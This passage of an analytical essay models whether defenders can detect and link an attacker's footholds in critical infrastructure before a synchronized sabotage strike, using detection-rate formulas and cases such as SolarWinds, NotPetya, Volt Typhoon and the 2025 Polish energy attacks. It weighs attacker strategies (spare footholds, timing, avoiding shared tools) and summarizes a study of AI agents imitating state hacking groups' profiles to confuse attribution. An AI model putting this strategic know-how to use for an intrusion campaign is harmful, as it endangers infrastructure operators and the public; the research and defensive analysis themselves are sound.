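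Overbuilding protects the attacker's capacity but makes discovery more likely. The chance that none of seventeen footholds is discovered is about 1 in 6,000, against 1 in 170 for ten. Overbuilding therefore makes sense only if the attacker believes that seven victims will each clean up their own network without the others learning anything useful. At the BRICKSTORM rate, the attacker gives up less secrecy, because thirteen footholds leave ten on average, with two or three discovered.

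Spares also have to be in the right sectors, since a spare foothold in a bank can't replace a lost one in a power company. If an attacker needs at least one working foothold in each of five sectors after 90 days, again at the espionage rate, starting with one per sector gives an 8 percent chance of covering all five. Starting with two per sector raises the chance to 42 percent, and starting with four raises it to 88 percent. With four per sector, or twenty footholds in all, the expected number of discoveries is eight. An attacker who wants only general disruption has an easier task, because any ten surviving footholds are enough.

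An attacker could replace each foothold as it is lost instead of preparing spares in advance. Keeping ten footholds running for 90 days at the espionage rate would lead to about five discoveries, fewer than the seven from overbuilding, if replacements are ready at once. Over a year, there would be about 21 discoveries, or nine at the BRICKSTORM rate. This buildup is a serious problem for an attacker who doesn't know when the strike will come, such as a government preparing for a war that may never start.

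In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) calculate when to use a "resource", meaning a way to exploit a particular weakness in a target's computers, and when to wait. A resource's Persistence is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner does not use it, and its Stealth is the chance that it will still work if the owner does. The owner knows the current stakes and how the stakes vary over time, but not when a high-stakes moment will arrive. The best policy is to use the resource whenever the stakes exceed a threshold. This threshold rises with Persistence, because the resource is more likely to still work after a wait, and falls with Stealth, because using the resource is less likely to make it stop working.

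In their illustration, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving. If the resource's Persistence is below about one half, its owner does best to use it immediately, however low the stakes. With a Persistence of 100 percent, the owner should wait for a roll of four or more.

A foothold with a mean dwell time of 400 days has a Persistence of 40 percent over a year. If an attacker needs ten such footholds and can't replace them, the Persistence of the whole set is about 1 in 9,000. Each foothold would need a Persistence of 93 percent for the set to have an even chance of surviving the year. Axelrod and Iliev find that low Stealth and large stakes in rare events favour waiting. A synchronized strike probably has both, because it exposes every foothold at once and is most valuable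 in a war. Needing many targets, however, favours striking early.

Their evidence on unused software flaws looks much better for the attacker. Over three years, other people rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers, which implies a Persistence close to 100 percent. But a victim can notice a foothold because it is already inside the network, while an unused flaw gives the victim nothing to notice.

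### Lohn's models of layered defence

Andrew Lohn, whose survey of AI and cyber conflict supports several premises of the argument from detection, has also published the mathematical models closest to these formulas. His models cover many attackers, or many attempts, against one defended organization. A synchronized strike has one attacker and many organizations, so his conclusions need some adapting to apply here.

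*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) compares two ways of using several imperfect layers of defence. In the strategy Lohn calls Blockade, the defender hopes at least one layer will stop each attacker. If each of *k* layers fails with probability *p*, an attacker gets past all of them with probability *p*^*k*, and the chance that at least one of *N* attackers does so is 1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*N*.

In the strategy Lohn calls Delay, the attacker eventually defeats every layer, but each one takes time, during which defenders may notice. If a layer takes τ days to defeat and defenders detect the attacker at a rate of λ per day, the chance of getting through all *k* layers unnoticed is e^(−λτ*k*). Lohn assumes a constant λ, which is appropriate if there is no reason to think the attacker becomes easier or harder to detect over time. The exponent has the same form as *nrT*, a rate multiplied by the total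 time at risk. Faster detection, longer delays and more layers therefore each reduce the attacker's chance exponentially.

For this formula, Lohn assumes that the attacker covers its tracks, so defenders can notice it only at the layer it is currently working on. An attacker with ten footholds, by contrast, can be detected in any of the ten networks until the strike.

Another of Lohn's Delay models comes closer to that situation. Each broken layer stays open to discovery, and defenders keep repairing the ones they find while the attacker breaks new ones. The number of broken layers rises until repairs keep pace with new breaks. It then levels off at the time defenders need to discover and repair a break, divided by the time the attacker needs to find and defeat a layer. A defender with more layers than that number can win while working more slowly than the attacker.

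The same reasoning applies to footholds. An attacker who gains one new foothold every *a* days and loses each at rate *r* will eventually hold about 1/(*ar*) on average. With one new foothold a month, that is about six at the espionage rate and thirteen at the BRICKSTORM rate. An attacker who needs ten at the espionage rate can't reach that number by waiting longer, because losses offset gains at about six. The attacker has to gain a new foothold at least every 18 days, by working faster or running more teams.

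Lohn is optimistic mainly because, under Blockade, the number of layers needed to hold the risk constant grows much more slowly than the number of attackers. He also finds that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among defences hurts. In the contest of continual breaking and repair, however, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of attackers. He calls this "playing whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for an organization with many enemies, unless the organization can impose long delays and make repairs quickly.

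Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, applies these models to AI. Automated attacks today are numerous but alike, so a defence that stops one copy of a worm usually stops them all. Lohn asks what would happen if AI made each attempt different enough to count as independent. When the risk is small, a defender can withstand about *L*/*p*^*k* independent attempts, where *L* is the acceptable chance of a breach, *p* is the chance that an attempt gets past one layer of defence, and *k* is the number of layers. Each added layer multiplies the number of attempts by 1/*p*.

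In one of his examples, each layer fails 43 percent of the time, but ten layers together keep the chance of a breach by five attackers to 0.1 percent. By the same formula, keeping that chance the same against a million times as many attempts would take about sixteen more layers. This works only if the layers fail independently, and 26 independent layers would be a lot for a small water utility.

The Delay version gives a similar result. If detecting an attacker takes on average as long as defeating a layer, about twenty layers are enough against a million attackers, and about 35 against a trillion. Speeding up attack and defence equally doesn't change each attempt's odds, but it allows more attempts in the same period. A few more layers can offset the extra attempts. A change in relative speed matters far more. With twenty layers, halving the speed of detection relative to attack raises a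 single attempt's chance of success from about 1 in 500 million to 1 in 22,000. Lohn doesn't predict whether AI will speed up attack or defence more. He notes that many steps on both sides are already automated, and that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

Lohn then considers an attacker who learns, so that each layer, once defeated, stays open until defenders discover the intrusion and repair everything. Defeating *k* layers takes about *k*(1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts on average, and defenders may notice any of them. If they notice each failure with probability *d*, the attacker completes the campaign undetected with probability (1 − *d*)^(*k*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

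His worked example has 100,000 such attackers, fifteen layers that each take about twenty attempts to break, and a 5 percent chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through all the layers is below 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts per layer or the chance of detection would cut it to around 1 in 100 million, whereas doubling the number of attackers would only about double it. A low chance of detection per attempt is therefore enough to catch an attacker who has to make hundreds of attempts. For the same reason, a half-percent daily chance of detecting each foothold is so dangerous to the attacker over 900 foothold-days.

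But Lohn's defender loses if any attacker gets through, whereas a synchronized strike needs many footholds in place at the same time. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63 percent, while the chance that two particular attempts both succeed is 1 in 10,000. More attempts therefore help an attacker who can use any target, but an attacker who needs every target in a specific set is less likely to succeed as that set grows.

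Repeated attempts narrow this gap. Lohn allows a discovered attacker to try again, and an attacker who can keep trying will eventually enter every target network. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of going unnoticed, entering ten networks takes about seventeen attempts and leads to about seven discoveries. Overbuilding gives the same numbers, because in both cases the attacker accepts more discoveries in order to succeed.

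Two of Lohn's simplifications affect how well this applies to one well-organized attacker. He assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, for fear that defenders would overhear, but a state or an AI system running thousands of attempts could apply the lessons of each one to the next. He also leaves out how repairs made after one attack can stop others. A password change or software patch can shut out every intruder who relied on the same weakness, and if the victim warns other organizations, they can make similar repairs before they have detected any intrusion themselves.

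## Shared tools and shared entry points

A repair at one organization can shut an intruder out of another only if the two footholds have something in common, such as the same malware, a server they both report to, or a supplier through which the intruder reached both. Such footholds tend to survive or fail together. The formula for independent footholds leaves this out, so it overestimates the chance of a first discovery and underestimates the losses that follow.

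### One method behind many footholds

Suppose an attacker holds fifty footholds that all depend on one method, and defenders have a 30 percent chance of finding that method before the strike. The attacker then has a 70 percent chance of losing nothing and a 30 percent chance of losing all fifty. If each foothold instead used an unrelated method with the same 30 percent risk, defenders would almost certainly find at least one, because the chance of missing all fifty is about 1 in 56 million. The attacker would nearly always lose roughly fifteen footholds, which is also the average loss with one shared method.

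The better arrangement depends on how many of the fifty the strike needs. The table assumes that defenders who discover a method will find every foothold built with it and no others.

| Separate methods | Chance of any discovery (%) | Chance of keeping at least 40 footholds (%) | Chance of keeping at least 25 (%) | Chance of losing all 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 49 | 91 | 9 |
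| 5 | 83 | 53 | 84 | 0.2 |
| 50 | over 99.9 | 8 | 99.9 | close to 0 |

An attacker who needs at least forty footholds does best with a single method, while one who can manage with half that many does better with several. Spare footholds don't help an attacker who uses a single method, because whatever exposes ten footholds also exposes seven more built the same way.

The example also assumes that the risk stays at 30 percent however many networks use the method. That is reasonable if the method is likely to be discovered outside the victims' networks, for instance at a supplier. It understates the attacker's risk if each additional victim might also notice the intrusion. If every foothold adds a 1 percent risk of its own, the chance of a discovery rises from 30 to 58 percent, and any discovery could expose all the footholds.

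Footholds can also share a detection rate that nobody knows in advance. Suppose an attacker holds ten footholds for 90 days, all with the same tool, and the tool is equally likely to have a detection rate of 0.57 percent a day or a tenth of that. The chance of at least one discovery is 99.4 percent at the higher rate and 40 percent at the lower one, for an average of 70 percent. Averaging the two rates first and putting 0.31 percent into the formula would overstate the chance at 94 percent.

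If 90 days pass without a discovery, such an attacker can infer that the odds are about 99 to 1 that the tool is the stealthy kind. The chance of another 90 days without a discovery is then 59 percent, twice what it was at the start. This inference holds only if the attacker would know about a discovery, but defenders sometimes watch an intruder for a while before they act.

### SolarWinds

Many US federal agencies used Orion, a program made by SolarWinds for monitoring and managing computer networks. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress, says that intruders breached SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SecurityWeek reports that they began testing alterations to Orion in October 2019 and sent altered updates to customers between March and June 2020.

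On 13 December 2020, SolarWinds wrote to about 33,000 customers of its Orion software. It told investors that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed an altered version (Paganini, 2020, *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*). In February 2021, a US official counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had exploited (White House, 2021, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*). SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates fewer than 100 customers. Either way, the intruders exploited well under 1 percent of the networks they could have entered. In a *Joint Statement* (2021), CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency), the FBI and others judged the purpose to be espionage.

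The security firm FireEye made the discovery that ended the operation. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was the source. By then the intruders had been spying on customers for almost nine months, as iTnews' *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised* reports, and had been inside SolarWinds for nearly two years.

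At least two organizations noticed signs of the SolarWinds campaign before FireEye did, but neither finding exposed it. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* cites *Wired* reporting that in late May 2020 the US Department of Justice saw unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion but did not grasp its significance. A longer *Wired* feature, which the journalist Mathew Ingram reposted, describes a security firm that twice evicted intruders from a think tank and saw them return in late June 2020. The firm's investigators traced the new entry to the server that ran the think tank's network management software.

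SolarWinds may have had the best chance to connect these cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleged that the company learned in mid-2020 of attacks on several customers that might trace back to Orion, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). The SEC also alleged that in October 2020 a customer whose network had been attacked asked whether SolarWinds had seen similar activity, and that an employee said no, then told a colleague he had lied, according to another law firm, Alston & Bird (2023). A judge dismissed most of the SEC's case in July 2024 (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024).

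Somebody noticed an intrusion within about three months, as one would expect with around a hundred active footholds, but nobody linked one intrusion to the rest for another six months. The case therefore gives more support to the premise that someone will notice one of many intrusions than to the premise that noticing one exposes the rest.

A rough calculation suggests that each foothold was very hard to find. If the intruders were active in each of the 109 organizations in the White House count for half of the nine months, or 135 days, the total is about 15,000 foothold-days. At the BRICKSTORM rate of 0.25 percent a day, about 31 victims should have noticed something. The public record shows about three, which implies a rate nearer 0.02 percent a day. The 135 days are a guess and some victims probably kept quiet, so the true rate could be several times higher. It would still be low, as expected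 before investigators have a lead.

Once FireEye had identified the altered update, it became easy to link the intrusions. Any organization could check whether it had installed an affected version, and SolarWinds knew who its customers were. The US government ordered users to disconnect the software. Checking who had received the update was much quicker than cleaning up the networks where the intruders had used it. In March 2021, three months later, some of the nine agencies were still waiting for an independent review to confirm that the intruders were gone, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021).

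Orion gave the intruders access to thousands of networks through one long intrusion, but to commit sabotage they would still have had to learn how each waterworks or substation runs. Every network in which they did that work would have become an active foothold that somebody could find. Anne Neuberger, the US official who gave the February count, nevertheless considered access on this scale more than espionage and said that it could become disruptive.

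### NotPetya

NotPetya is the closest thing on record to a synchronized strike across many sectors, and its makers skipped most of the preparation for individual targets that the argument from detection assumes is necessary. They too went through a supplier, the Ukrainian firm behind the popular tax accounting program M.E.Doc. US prosecutors blame both NotPetya and the 2015 blackout on Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

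The supplier sent out altered updates on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017, according to research by the security firm ESET, reported by SecurityWeek. On 27 June, malware delivered through the last update began spreading by itself and destroying data. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* reports that Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the damage at an estimated $10 billion across at least 65 countries, with three-quarters of the reported infections in Ukraine.

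The report describes in detail how the attack affected one victim, the Danish shipping company Maersk. Its Ukrainian office installed the update on 22 June. Five days later the malware crossed the company's global network in seven minutes and disabled it within about an hour. Seventeen port terminals had trouble with cranes or gates. Maersk switched to manual work, needed 13 days to restore its global applications, and replaced 49,000 computers. In the United States, two hospitals in Pennsylvania lost access to critical systems for about a week, according to the Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). A parcel carrier, a drug manufacturer and the hospitals' owner together lost nearly $1 billion.

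Only the foothold at the supplier had to stay hidden for long, and it lasted at least 74 days. The plan still looks reckless when measured in foothold-days, since two thousand companies for five days each would make 10,000, enough for about 25 discoveries at the BRICKSTORM rate. The real total was smaller, because the malware reached some companies only on the last day. Idaho National Laboratory lists some twenty signs that Maersk's staff had a fair chance of noticing in the five days before the attack, but even a victim who noticed one would have had less than a week to understand it and warn the others.

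The attackers nearly exposed that foothold on 18 May, when they used M.E.Doc to spread other malware, called XData. According to Maschmeyer, it infected 134 victims. ESET published a tool that let victims recover their files, but says the outbreak attracted little attention. The supplier seems not to have realized that anyone had tampered with its updates, since several it issued between late April and June were clean. NotPetya followed 40 days after XData, and a thorough investigation of XData might have prevented it.

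The attackers gave up control to get this speed and scale. Maschmeyer argues that the scale was partly an accident, citing forensic work which concluded that the attackers had underestimated how far the malware would spread. The malware even reached Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft was among the victims. The damage cut Ukraine's economic output for 2017 by about 0.5 percent, a much larger effect than that of any earlier Sandworm operation, but Ukraine did not change its policy towards the European Union. The attack also led to sanctions and indictments against Russia's military intelligence service.

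Four months later the same group released BadRabbit, which shared most of NotPetya's code but did not spread automatically. This gave the attackers more control, but Maschmeyer counts twelve months of preparation, against six for NotPetya, and only about 200 targets, a tiny fraction of NotPetya's total. Even then, 65 percent of the victims were in Russia, although he thinks the only victims Sandworm chose deliberately were critical infrastructure in Ukraine.

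NotPetya's effects were also imprecise. It destroyed data on Windows computers but did not operate machinery, so the harm to ports and hospitals depended on how much they relied on those computers. An attacker using this approach can't choose to black out one region for three days or to spare the networks it depends on. That matters more to a government planning a war, which has allies and its own economy to protect, than to an attacker who only wants havoc. The Department of Justice accused Sandworm of sabotaging Russia's perceived enemies "regardless of the consequences to innocent bystanders".

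Only some strikes therefore require separate preparation for each target. Attackers can wreck office computers in thousands of organizations at once through a single supplier. There is no comparable case of one supplier giving an attacker working control over the physical processes of many different plants.

### How investigators link intrusions

Investigators usually start linking intrusions from a small, specific trace, such as a file, a server address or a program's version number. Those at one victim work out which traces, or indicators, belong to the intruder, and other organizations search their own systems and old records for a match. A match often leads to more traces, which investigators add to their list of indicators.

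Governments can speed this up. After the SolarWinds discovery, the FBI, CISA and the office that oversees US intelligence formed a joint group with help from the National Security Agency, according to GAO. CISA ordered federal agencies to take specific steps. Several agencies published joint advisories on the attacker's tools and targets, and released software that helped other organizations search. The agencies formed a second group in March 2021, when Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email servers. An organization that fixed those flaws without searching its network might have left the attackers inside.

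Some links between operations take much longer to establish. Soon after the second Ukrainian blackout, in December 2016, researchers suspected that the group later responsible for NotPetya had caused it. They had no public evidence until October 2018, when ESET reported that in April it had found the group trying to use a new backdoor that looked like an improved version of the one from the blackout. The attackers had reused code to save work, and that code publicly connected two of their operations.

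Related intrusions can go unlinked when a victim removes an intruder without asking who else might be affected, as seems to have happened at the Department of Justice in May 2020. They can also go unlinked because nobody can see several victims' networks at once. Neuberger said that US intelligence agencies have almost no view of private networks, that the SolarWinds intruders had worked from inside the United States, and that legal barriers discourage companies from telling the government what they find. SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* reports that officials told GAO's auditors that sharing within the government was also slow, largely because of statutory limits, and that they often exchanged information manually by e-mail.

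An organization can't use even a good list of indicators to search records it has deleted. GAO found that agencies had kept very different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

A small change to the model shows how much these failures matter. Suppose that each discovery has a probability *q* of exposing the whole campaign, and otherwise costs the attacker a single foothold. If defenders find any given foothold before the strike with probability *p*, then the chance that *n* footholds lead to exposure is

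P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

For ten footholds held for 90 days at the espionage rate, *p* is 40 percent, and defenders have a 99.4 percent chance of discovering at least one. The chance of exposure is lower, at 89 percent if *q* is one half, 65 percent if it is one quarter and 34 percent if it is one tenth.

SolarWinds and NotPetya give a very crude estimate of *q*. Four known discoveries came before those two operations ended: the Justice Department's, the think tank's, FireEye's and the XData outbreak. Only FireEye's exposed the campaign in time to matter, which suggests a value of about one quarter. Four cases are far too few to rely on, and both operations are famous because they went so far before anyone stopped them. Including campaigns that investigators linked at the first discovery would raise the figure, but those campaigns attract less attention.

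The four outcomes are also not independent. The Justice Department and the think tank each identified a suspicious server running network management software. If either had persuaded SolarWinds to examine its updates, the campaign would probably have ended in the summer. Failures to link intrusions can also have a common cause, in this case a supplier that did not recognize the problem.

### One AI model in the guise of several groups

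Investigators also link intrusions by behaviour. Security firms track advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled and patient attackers usually backed by a state, and give each group a name and a profile of its habits. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of these profiles called ATT&CK. If an AI system could follow any profile on request, one attacker might break into ten networks and leave traces that match several groups.

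Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic APTs*. They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the catalogue's descriptions of five groups: three Russian (including Sandworm), one Chinese and one North Korean. Each agent attacked two simulated networks, one of about 20 machines modelled on a technology company and one of about 15 modelled on a hospital operator and a government agency. An AI defender had a 30-minute head start to secure the network. With two defender models, there were 20 runs of about six hours each.

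The attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the company network. They failed in all ten runs on the other network, which had much stronger internal barriers. Neither the assigned group nor the defender model changed this pattern. On the company network, the defender noticed the attack after 8 minutes to about 2 hours in seven runs and never noticed it in the other three.

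Balassone and colleagues measured the imitation by checking how many of the techniques an agent used on the company network appear in the official profile of its assigned group. The share ranged from 55 percent for the North Korean group to 80 percent for APT29, the Russian foreign intelligence group that the US government blames for the SolarWinds breach. They conclude that such agents could pass for the real groups, and that an individual could now stage an attack that looks like the work of a foreign state.

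Their other results make this conclusion look too strong. All 20 runs began with the same three techniques, whichever group the agent was supposed to imitate. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agents took the same additional step, which was in none of the profiles. Differences between the groups appeared only late in an attack, if the agent got that far. No run included custom malware or serious efforts at concealment, though several of the real groups are known for both. The shares of 55 to 80 percent are also hard to interpret, because many groups use the same common techniques, so an agent that ignored its instructions would still match any profile to some extent. Balassone and colleagues themselves write that the agents' behaviour was too generic for a defender to tell one supposed group from another.

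The tests used one attacking model in one software framework. A preliminary trial in a second framework reproduced the distinctive marks of two of the five groups. Newer models may follow a profile more closely.

Imitating another group's habits would hinder attribution, or naming the attacker, more than it would hinder linking the intrusions. Investigators can connect two intrusions without knowing who is behind either. Every Orion customer had a warning three weeks before the US government called the SolarWinds intruders "likely Russian" in January 2021. The altered update connected the intrusions, and false habits would not have hidden it. False habits would help an attacker most where the footholds share no tool, server or supplier, because behaviour is then among the few clues left. Analysts who sort cases by group might attribute one intrusion to a Russian group and the next to a North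 Korean one.

Attackers have so far reused tools largely because building them takes skilled labour. AI could make that labour cheap by writing new tools for each target. An attacker could then have many footholds without the shared code that exposed Sandworm in 2018.

The similarity of the 20 runs is a disadvantage for such an attacker. If one model plans every intrusion, its patterns are a shared method, and defenders who learn to recognize them could search for all of its footholds at once. But other people use the same models, so an analyst who finds the same first steps at a bank and a water company may be looking at one campaign or at two unrelated criminals using the same AI service.

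## Whether discovery prevents the strike

Investigators who have connected several intrusions still have to remove the attacker from those networks and protect the ones nobody has searched. The argument from detection relies on their being able to do this before the strike. The Ukrainian power companies failed to do so in 2015 despite months of warning.

### Five stages of discovery

"Discovery" can refer to any of five events, which may be months or years apart.

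1. An alert: software or a member of staff notices something odd.
2. Recognition as an intrusion: someone works out that the cause is an outsider and not a fault or a colleague.
3. Recognition as a campaign: someone connects the intrusion to others, or sees that its purpose is sabotage.
4. Removal: the victim shuts the intruder out and checks that nothing remains.
5. Protection of targets not yet found: other organizations search their networks, isolate their machinery or get ready to run it by hand.

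Defenders can get stuck at any of these stages. The Ukrainian companies recognized an intrusion but got no further, and in the SolarWinds case the US Justice Department did not get past an alert.

A dwell time normally ends when someone recognizes an intrusion, so an ignored alert doesn't end it. The detection rates calculated from dwell times therefore already include the delay between alert and recognition. They don't measure how long the later stages take, and no comparable yearly statistics seem to exist for those stages.

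Defensive steps can happen in different orders. A utility can put its machinery under manual control before it knows who is in its network, and a supplier can protect customers who never noticed a problem by withdrawing a bad update. Investigators sometimes delay removing an intruder from one network because doing so would alert the attacker to the investigation.

### The response lag

Suppose an attacker holds *n* footholds for a whole preparation window of *T* days, and defenders have a response lag of *R* days between the first detection and effective action. A discovery is then useful only if it comes in the first *T* − *R* days, so at a detection rate of *r* per day

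P(discovery in time) = 1 − e^(−*nr*(*T* − *R*)).

If the lag is as long as the window, the chance is zero. The table shows the result for ten footholds and a 90-day window, at the espionage and BRICKSTORM rates used earlier.

| Response lag (days) | Chance of a discovery in time, 122-day median (%) | Chance of a discovery in time, 400-day mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 89 |
| 7 | 99 | 87 |
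| 30 | 97 | 78 |
| 60 | 82 | 53 |
| 80 | 43 | 22 |

At the espionage rate, a lag of a month only slightly lowers the defenders' chance of preventing the strike, because the first discovery is expected after 18 days, when most of the window is still left. A lag of 60 days cuts that chance to 82 percent. The same lag lowers it much more against a stealthier attacker, whose first mistake tends to come too late.

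The lag also gives an attacker more reason to hurry. At the espionage rate, halving the window from 90 to 45 days lowers the chance of any discovery only slightly, from 99.4 to 92 percent, but with a 30-day lag it lowers the chance of a discovery in time from 97 to 57 percent.

These figures assume that the attacker has all ten footholds from the first day. An attacker who gains one every nine days has few footholds early in the window and many near the end, when a discovery comes too late to help. At the espionage rate, the chance of any discovery is then 94 percent, but with a 60-day lag the chance of a discovery in time is 31 percent. At the BRICKSTORM rate, the chance of a discovery in time is 15 percent.

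Real lags can vary from victim to victim or for the whole country at once, and the difference affects the chance of a timely discovery. Suppose half of all discoveries lead to effective action within 10 days and the other half take 110, for an average of 60. If some victims are quick and others slow, the chance of a timely discovery among ten footholds is 87 percent, since one quick victim is enough. If the whole country is either quick or slow, for example because every response waits on one government agency, the chance is 49 percent.

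Spare footholds also make a strike harder to prevent. If the strike needs all ten of the attacker's footholds, evicting the intruder from one network can stop it, but if it needs forty of fifty, defenders have to clear eleven, which takes longer. SolarWinds and NotPetya suggest that roughly one discovery in four exposes the campaign. If that is right, a lag of 60 days cuts the chance of timely exposure from 65 to 33 percent for ten footholds discovered at the espionage rate.

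Sixty days is only an illustration. The best-documented case of pre-positioning has taken far longer.

### Volt Typhoon

On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly described a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft called Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) summarizes the findings. Since mid-2021, the group had gained access to infrastructure organizations in Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, and on the US mainland. These organizations were in communications, manufacturing, utilities, transportation, construction, shipping, government, information technology and education. Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

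In February 2024, the US agencies CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI concluded in a joint advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, that the activity disclosed in 2023 was part of a broader campaign. They had confirmed intrusions into the IT networks of multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. Some victims were small organizations with limited security that served larger ones or important places. The intruders had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

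The agencies now had high confidence that the purpose was pre-positioning. The choice of targets did not fit espionage, and after getting in, the intruders did little except learn about the network and make sure they could return. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

About nine months passed between the first public report and the public finding, in February 2024, that this was a wide campaign to prepare for sabotage. The campaign's estimated start also moved back to early 2019, more than two years before the start date in the 2023 report.

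The formula for independent footholds doesn't fit this case well. Ten footholds held from early 2019 to May 2023 come to about 15,600 foothold-days, and at the BRICKSTORM rate defenders should have made about 39 discoveries. Either these footholds were much harder to find than the average BRICKSTORM case, or victims found some of them and never learned that they belonged to a campaign. It isn't possible to tell which from the public record, because the agencies haven't said when anyone first noticed one of the footholds.

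#### Efforts to remove it

Around the turn of 2024, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked routers through which the group had been connecting to its victims. This cut off one route but did not by itself evict the group from any water company or phone carrier, and the group already had a replacement network. *Silent Train* (2026), by Black Lotus Labs at the American telecommunications company Lumen, reports that the lab saw the replacement in regular use in November 2023, shortly before the first takedown.

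Over the next three years, Lumen notified hundreds of victims, or more than one a week. The victims included water, energy, rail, aviation, shipping and emergency services organizations, as well as defence contractors and government bodies. The group focused most on Hawaii, California and Texas. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who add Energy Department facilities and utilities to this list.

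Michael Horka, who led the research described in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), said the findings are not "a complete census" of Volt Typhoon's activity. He also said that removing individual pieces of the network is much easier than removing the group's ability to rebuild it.

Official statements offer little reassurance. *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 CISA and partner agencies abroad warned again about covert Chinese networks and named Volt Typhoon among the groups that use them. Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, reports that in August the FBI and the Justice Department seized internet domains linked to a years-long effort by China-linked hackers against American infrastructure.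 No agency appears to have published a count of remaining footholds or declared any sector clear.

CISA's acting head has called major infrastructure disruptions inevitable. In *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, Geller (2026) describes a wider shift in US strategy from preventing attacks to recovering from them.

#### What the case is evidence for

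Supporters of the detection argument can point out that defenders found this campaign in several sectors before any strike, and that there was only one publicly confirmed case in which the intruders had reached a control system. On that reading, the intruders still had most of the slow work on machinery to do, which gave defenders time to act. The hunt for intruders also leaves a Chinese planner unsure which footholds would still work on the day of a strike, and that uncertainty matters most for a plan that depends on many of them at once.

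A sceptic can answer that the group was discovered after more than four years and is still at work more than three years later. If stopping the strike means removing every foothold, the response lag already exceeds 1,200 days. The sceptic can also cite *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations. It says that China maintains dormant access to critical systems, and that the United States and its private partners have limited insight into the scope of these campaigns.

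I think the sceptic has the stronger argument about speed, but neither side can point to a test of whether discovery prevents a strike. The footholds were meant for a major crisis or war, and China and the United States have not been at war, so the absence of a strike doesn't show that discovery prevented one.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

In Poland, the attacker did strike. On 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures, coordinated attacks hit energy sites across the country. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency team, lists at least 30 wind and solar farms, a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company apparently chosen only because it was an easy target. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added a smaller heat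 and power plant serving about 50,000 residents.

| Energy target | Earliest known activity in 2025 | Known alerts before the strike | Effect on 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heat and power plant | March | Security software flagged suspected password theft by July | Security software stopped a data-destroying program on more than 100 machines |
| 30 or more wind and solar farms | 8 December | None reported | Grid operators lost remote contact, but generation continued |
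| Smaller heat and power plant | 18 December | None reported | A steam turbine and water treatment stopped briefly, but heating continued |

At the large plant, defenders had an alert at least five months before the strike. CERT Polska does not describe the intruder being evicted at that time, and it could not fully confirm that the same intruder was active in the spring and summer and again late in the year. If it was the same intruder, the preparation period lasted about nine months.

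Identifying the intruder in July might not have helped much. CERT Polska traced the attack to infrastructure used by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, and this was the first destructive operation publicly attributed to that group. An analyst who recognized the group in the summer would have had good reason to expect spying. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the formal attribution to Russia's Federal Security Service came in July 2026, more than six months after the strike.

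The smaller plant shows how little time a quick attacker leaves defenders. The intruder was there for 11 days, and at the espionage rate the chance of detection in that time is 6 percent. Even discovery on the first day would have left defenders less than two weeks over Christmas to act. The intruder left traces, including failed logins and a scan of the network on a Sunday, but investigators pieced them together only afterwards.

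Staff at that plant did not recognize the attack while it was under way. Maintenance was in progress, so they blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day, so it linked the incidents only after the strike. It then needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

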